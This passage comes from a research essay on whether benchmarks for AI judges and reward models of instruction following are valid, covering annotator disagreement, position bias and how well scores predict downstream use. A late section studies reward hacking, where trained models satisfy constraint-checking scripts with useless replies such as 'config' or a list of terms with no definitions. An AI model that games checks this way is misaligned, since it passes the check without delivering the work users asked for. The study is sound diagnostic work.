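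| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Both outputs refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| An output contains an error | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified request can have more than one valid reading. In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One output describes the server in the first person, while the other shows the prompt where a user would type commands. Either could be what the user wanted.

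Disputes most often come from differences in style. For example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one output answers in 356 words and the other in 53. LLMBar's curators would presumably have dropped or edited a pair like this, since neither length breaks the instruction.

This list has no category for conflicting requirements, but *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. In the study, 21 language models chose between outputs in 50,013 pairs and said which output had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. Among the 19 models left after excluding two that strongly favoured one position, those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the 19 models split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all of them found the second more specific,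 and the 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time.

These results suggest that judges often notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. However, the attribute agreement figures were also calculated after filtering. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the outputs was swapped. On the pairs that most divided the judges, only about 19% of comparisons met this condition. For the human study, the researchers chose two or three attributes per case. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, where judges who picked different winners agreed 64.2% of the time.

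IF-RewardBench's rule assigns no preference when each output meets a requirement that the other breaks, which avoids having to decide which fault is worse. Someone who has to use one of the two outputs must still make that decision.

The last possible cause is a lapse of attention. The "error" row in the table doesn't measure this, because it counts faults in the outputs, which annotators may miss or consider more or less serious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is limited, because they assigned the causes by analysing the examples themselves. Two outputs nearly always differ in length or format, but a careless click can't be detected from either text. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes in 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58.

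Random lapses should not form a pattern, so consistent differences between annotators would suggest another cause. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences among four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. One used "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". A classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With 50 labels and explanations averaged, it was right 96% of the time. Some of this accuracy must come from how people write rather than how they judge. An annotator can also be consistently wrong, for example by always overlooking a word limit.

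### When both answers are reasonable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) define rating indeterminacy as the condition in which a rater could consider more than one rating of an item correct. It has two sources. An item is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to settle its meaning. For example, "William is such a Cheesehead!" may be an affectionate remark about a Green Bay Packers fan or, to a Dutch reader, a wartime slur. An item is vague if the instructions don't say where to draw the line, as when annotators must decide whether a text is "toxic" without a full definition.

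One person can think both answers are reasonable, which is different from disagreement between people. Most preference studies hide this difference by making annotators choose one answer (forced choice). The alternative is to let them mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pair, and those who accept both answers choose at random when they have to pick one.

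| | Accept only output 1 | Accept only output 2 | Accept both | Choose output 1 when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Group B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

In each group, two randomly chosen people would make the same forced choice 52% of the time. But 40% of group A would consider a gold label of 1 wrong, while nobody in group B would. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these situations unless the instructions specify what raters should do when several answers are reasonable.

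Response sets can still contain mistakes. An annotator who misses that a library notice omits the closing time may mark it as acceptable, and the response set will look like a genuine difference of interpretation. *BayesJudge* (2026) tries to separate mistakes from differences of interpretation statistically, by estimating how ambiguous each pair is, how each rater tends to err and how the order of the outputs affects the choice. It needs no gold labels, but it assumes that each rater's pattern of errors stays the same across the kind of material being tested. Asking annotators for a short reason is a more direct check, because another person can see whether the reason contradicts the text.

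### Can forced choice pick the wrong judge?

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They chose the judge that agreed most with people's forced choices, then measured how well it did on a practical task, such as deciding which outputs to block. It performed up to 31% worse than the judge they would have chosen using response sets.

In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices on a toxicity task, while Mistral Small came seventh. But Mistral Small's decisions about what to block were the most consistent with people's, and Claude's were 30% worse. The models differed in how they chose when they considered both answers reasonable, so a judge could share people's view of an item and still give a different forced answer.

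The human ratings in this comparison were partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the models. The result shows that using forced choice can lead to selecting a much worse judge, but not how often this happens with real annotators. On some tasks, both methods led to the same judge.

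The tasks covered toxicity, relevance, fluency, factual consistency and similar properties, but none compared how well two outputs followed an instruction. The effect should be smaller on LLMBar than on the unfiltered data its pairs came from, because LLMBar's curators tried to remove pairs with two reasonable answers.

### Ties, soft labels and response sets

A tie option is the simplest way to record that both outputs are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues recommend one for comparisons between outputs, provided annotators are told exactly when to use it. "Choose a tie if a reasonable user could prefer either output" is clear enough to apply. Without such a rule, annotators will mean different things by a tie.

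A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each output, such as 60% and 40%, instead of only the winner. It doesn't record why annotators disagreed, so two pairs with the same split get the same soft label even if the reasons differ. Soft labels also require many annotators. Estimating a 60% share to within ten points takes about 92 people per pair, and with two people the only possible values are 0%, 50% and 100%.

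A response set can be summarised by the share of people who accept each output. That gives (0.6, 0.4) for group A and (1.0, 0.8) for group B. A judge that always accepts both outputs gives (1, 1), and its squared distance from each group is

Group A: (1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.52

Group B: (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

The judge matches group B closely but group A poorly, which the forced choices could not show. In the 2025 study, averaging this distance over all items was the most reliable way to choose a judge. Response sets take annotators more effort, but the researchers did almost as well when they collected both kinds of rating on just 100 items and only forced choices on the rest.

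Disagreement can also be useful in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. On MultiPref, it matched annotators' preferences about as often as a standard model (66.4% against 66.3%) but was better at detecting disagreement. It would rank a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model, though 61.5% is still too low for it to replace human labels.

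### Should benchmark makers remove disputed pairs?

There is a good case for removing disputed pairs from the score. If half of careful readers would reject a gold label, a judge that rejects it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that most disagreement is not noise, still recommend that general benchmarks scored by language models use only prompts on which people largely agree. They examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether the model should comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured complying. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an underspecified request, and that model lost in five of the six. A developer who wants models to ask such questions would lose points for a defensible policy. LLMBar's nickname item has the opposite bias, since its gold label favours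 the output that asks for clarification.

Without disputed pairs, a benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises that there is no clear winner. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). By Zhang and colleagues' figures, pairs disputed because of an underspecified request make up about 8% of MultiPref and 5% of HelpSteer2, and a judge will encounter such pairs in everyday use.

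Clearer instructions resolve some disputes. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. When the same three people labelled the same texts again, their chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, although two of the smaller language models did worse with the longer instructions. LLMBar's curators could have added a rule on whether a clarifying question counts as following an instruction, which would settle the nickname item without changing the user's request. But the rule would be a policy choice, and annotators who followed it would agree even if many users wanted something else.

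Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between language models to find borderline cases for people to review. This is sensible for labelling a large collection of texts, but risky as an automatic filter for a benchmark meant to be hard for models. In IF-RewardBench, at least a third of the model judges chose the less popular output on 43.1% of pairs, the highest share among the 17 datasets that Cao and colleagues examined. The lowest was 7.7%, in RewardBench. Yet two annotators had confirmed every preference in IF-RewardBench as correct and unambiguous. Dropping every pair that divided the models would have removed many that people found clear.

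Benchmark makers can score judges on the clear pairs and still publish the disputed ones separately, with each annotator's label and reason. HelpSteer2's original release left out the samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because the dataset's creators supplied the individual labels. Publishing the disputed pairs with their labels lets other researchers test whether a judge calls a tie when people are divided, or ask new annotators whether those pairs were really unclear.

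## What evidence beyond agreement supports validity?

A benchmark whose labels are all correct can still lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. It may leave out the kinds of instructions the judge will be used on, or its labels may be predictable from something other than instruction following, such as response length. Annotator agreement doesn't detect either problem, so researchers need other tests.

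### Do the items cover real instructions?

Every LLMBar item is a single message with two replies. Of IF-RewardBench's 842 instructions, 393 are single messages and 202 come at the end of a longer conversation. The other 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. LLMBar's narrower coverage would hardly matter if judges did equally well on all three types.

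Wen and colleagues had judges compare whole responses, as they do in LLMBar, and scored the resulting rankings with Kendall's correlation.

| Judge | Single messages | Longer conversations | All with a system prompt | System prompt conflicts with user | System prompt, other items (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
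| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 | −0.568 | 0.38 |

All four judges score lower on longer conversations. Scores also drop with system prompts, but most of that drop comes from 50 instructions from one source, where the system prompt often conflicts with the user's request. The last column gives estimated scores without those 50, assuming that every instruction counts equally. Of the 16 judges, 14 scored below zero on those 50 instructions. If there were no ties, GLM-4.6's score would mean that it ordered only about 22% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

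In one of these items, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The gold label favours the response that obeys the system prompt, because developers need their standing instructions to take priority. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 described both responses accurately but chose the one that did what the user asked, applying a different rule about whose instructions come first. A benchmark of single messages could not have revealed this difference.

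IF-RewardBench covers more kinds of instruction than LLMBar, but it isn't a representative sample of everyday use. Only 204 of its instructions come directly from real applications, while 538 come from other benchmarks. A language model wrote the remaining 100 by adding constraints to simpler requests. Wen and colleagues also filtered about 24,600 candidates for quality and complexity, so easy requests are probably under-represented. The results show where judges fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

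### Could a judge match the labels without checking the instruction?

In IF-RewardBench, choosing by length would do no better than guessing. Preferred responses average 1,276 characters and the others 1,248, and the preferred response is longer in 49.35% of pairs.

A judge could also pick the better output by learning to recognise which model wrote it. This could work on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, because the better output always comes from the same weak model. IF-RewardBench prevents it by taking all the responses to an instruction from one model.

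Neither control rules out differences in writing quality between responses from one model. The final review may even have introduced some, because annotators removed preferences in which the losing response was better written. In the remaining pairs, the winner is written at least as well as the loser, so a judge that looks only at the writing might beat chance. Researchers could test for this directly by having people rate the writing without seeing the instructions, then checking whether the ratings predict the labels.

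Reward models' scores provide indirect evidence that this shortcut is weak. These models learn to recognise generally good answers, but the best of the eight that Wen and colleagues tested had a Kendall correlation of only 0.133, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

Norman and colleagues tested whether judges favour longer outputs. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These values are suspiciously small. Even with all 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.016, yet 17 judges were below 0.005. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so any real preference for length would have cancelled out if the calculation didn't reverse the length difference when the outputs were swapped.

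### Do benchmark scores predict which judges are useful?

Wen and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well judges pick the best of several responses. They took 300 new instructions from an online chat platform and had a model write eight responses to each. Annotators recorded which constraints each response met. Fifteen judges then picked the best response to each instruction, and each judge's score was the average share of constraints its picks met.

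The scores ranged from 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 85.7% for GPT-5-mini. Llama's ranking on IF-RewardBench was no better than chance, so 79.6% is probably close to the score from random picks.

Wen and colleagues compare the benchmarks using Somers' D, which is the share of judge pairs that a benchmark puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A pair is in the right order if the judge with the higher benchmark score also picked better responses. A D of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than chance. The values below are calculated from the judges' published scores.

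| Benchmark | Pairs of judges in the right order | Somers' D | Somers' D without the four best judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 96 of 105 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LLMBar, adversarial subset | 85 of 105 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 84 of 105 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| The 444 GPT-4o pairs from *Agentic Reward Modeling* | 83 of 105 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

All four benchmarks predict the outcome to some extent, and IF-RewardBench predicts it best. A high correlation could reflect general ability, since a more capable model tends to do better on any benchmark and also to pick better responses. The last column partly addresses this by leaving out the four judges that picked the best responses. IF-RewardBench still predicts best, although the remaining 11 judges vary a good deal in ability.

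The test also favours IF-RewardBench because the two share a labelling procedure, the 16 models that write the responses, and the format of eight responses from one model. If the procedure tends to miss some kind of failure, it will do so in both the benchmark and the outcome, and the correlation will still be high. A fairer test would have people who know nothing about the checklists choose the response that best does what the user asked.

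One judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, accounts for part of LLMBar's lower figure. Without it, LLMBar's Somers' D rises from 0.63 to 0.69. Skywork tied with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 88.1% on LLMBar's adversarial subset but ranked eighth of 15 at picking responses. Land and Bikel had already suspected this reward model of fitting benchmark labels too closely. A benchmark can therefore lose predictive value when developers train on its items, even if its labels and agreement rate stay the same.

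### Does a better score lead to a better trained model?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original model wrote 16 responses, and the reward model chose the best one and scored the others. The copy then learned to favour the chosen response over one of the others. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes between the trained copies and three models without this training.

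The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama 1178, a gap that corresponds to the best copy winning about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training had not noticeably helped them. The copy trained with Nemotron-4 340B scored lowest, although that reward model had done well on both LLMBar subsets.

Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores, which include the LLMBar pairs, were negatively correlated with voters' preferences. They had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a relationship that holds across all models can disappear or reverse among the top few, so the result doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign. But developers usually have to choose among the top few, so the result is still a practical problem. Malik and colleagues observe that better evaluation of reward models has not been matched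 by better results when developers use the models.

Frick and colleagues' own benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine models, so one was more likely to do well by chance.

In their published scores, accuracy at recognising which response satisfied IFEval's checkable constraints had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the votes, compared with 0.75 for recognising correct answers in mathematics. The sample is too small to show that the difference is real, but if it is, it may have more to do with the voters than with the constraints. Voters choose the reply they prefer, so a reward model that is good at detecting broken constraints won't necessarily produce a model they like. Wen and colleagues measured whether responses met the constraints, which is closer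 to what an instruction-following benchmark should predict.

### Why do judges change places between benchmarks?

Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rank changed the most, falling 15 places from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some passages in the paper give the drop as 14 places, but the published scores show it was 15. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on every benchmark.

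This is partly because the judges' scores are so close on MT-Bench. All 21 judges had raw agreement with the human labels between 78.8% and 85.1%, so a tiny difference can change a judge's rank by several places. Llama's agreement was 84.1%, one point below the highest. On JudgeBench, the range is 64.5% to 96.4%, and Llama was 30 points below the top.

MT-Bench also measures something different from JudgeBench, since it tests preference while JudgeBench tests correctness, often in mathematics or coding. A judge model may be good at recognising replies that people will like but unable to check a proof. A change in its rank between the two benchmarks would then reflect a real difference in its abilities, and both benchmarks could be valid.

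A fairer check is whether two benchmarks with the same purpose rank judges similarly. LLMBar's adversarial subset and IF-RewardBench put 92 of 105 pairs of judges (88%) in the same order, compared with 68% for MT-Bench and JudgeBench and 50% expected by chance. This suggests that LLMBar and IF-RewardBench measure something in common. But Wen and colleagues' judges include several small, weak models, which any benchmark would place near the bottom. A stronger test would also rank the same judges on a mathematics benchmark. If LLMBar's ranking matched the mathematics ranking at least as closely as it matched IF-RewardBench's, general ability would be the likelier explanation for the agreement.

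### How can a judge be repeatable and biased?

Norman and colleagues also ran judges three to five times on the same pairs. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet they had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125.

Suppose a judge decides 81 of 100 pairs on their content and picks whichever output comes first on the other 19. If it does this on every run, its repeat reliability is perfect, but reversing the order of the outputs changes its verdict on those 19 pairs. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed.

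High repeat reliability is unsurprising here because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word almost every time. On JudgeBench, which has harder pairs, Qwen's repeat reliability was still 0.979, but Qwen changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the two responses switched order.

The published bias figures may be too high. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first output's win rate, over both orders, is from 50%. The invented judge favours the first output in 119 of 200 verdicts, or 59.5%, so its bias is 0.095. The difference between the two positions' win rates is 0.19, almost exactly the figure published for Qwen. If the researchers reported this difference instead of bias as they defined it, both judges' bias would be below their threshold of 0.10 for severe bias. Even then, Qwen's verdict would depend on the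 order in nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs.

### Literal and intended compliance

Surge AI warned that a script would pass replies that comply with the constraints but are useless, and current models sometimes write them. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using IFBench, whose scripts check constraints added to ordinary requests. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it received only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4.", and the script passed it. Three language models rated how well each reply answered the request on a scale of 1 to 10. The first reply averaged 9.33 and the second 2.00.

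Training against such scripts makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations with a reward for each constraint met. The average share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. In two examples, a trained model's reply passed without giving the information requested. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, and the model listed the four words with the right marker but defined none of them. Another prompt asked what a piece of code does, with no word repeated more than five times, and the model replied "config".

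Yoon and colleagues show that much of the loss of quality was avoidable. In training, they added a small bonus for replies that would also be reasonably likely if the model had seen only the request, and gave no reward to suspiciously predictable replies, which were often repetitive. Models trained this way passed 34.6% of prompts with an average quality of 4.59. On benchmarks with broader criteria, they beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models given ordinary training did so in 14. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a strict limit on wording leaves less room for explanation. The rating prompt also rewards depth and creativity, which puts short replies at a disadvantage.

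IF-RewardBench's guidelines partly protect against this problem by counting the basic task as a constraint. However, the published checklist for the Algiers item covers only the quotation marks and the number of sentences, so a sentence on an unrelated topic would pass if it were in double quotation marks. About a quarter of the benchmark's instructions come from sources with scripts, and their checklists may have the same gap. The annotators should catch a winning response that ignores the question in their final review, but the constraint labels would not show the error.

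Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI (2026) describe a subtler case in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, in which even a careful reader could write the wrong criterion. A user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The researchers therefore have experts restate what the user wants and why before writing any criteria.

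This probably brings the criteria closer to the user's purpose, but it can also make agreement harder, since two experts may infer different purposes from the same message. Two annotators told only to count words would nearly always agree, so researchers who chose criteria by agreement alone would tend to keep the literal ones.

Mehta and colleagues also check whether the verdict on each criterion changes when it should. An expert grades a reply by hand and compares the result with a language model's verdict. The expert then edits the reply so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants, and the model then gave the right verdict on both the original and the edited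 poem.
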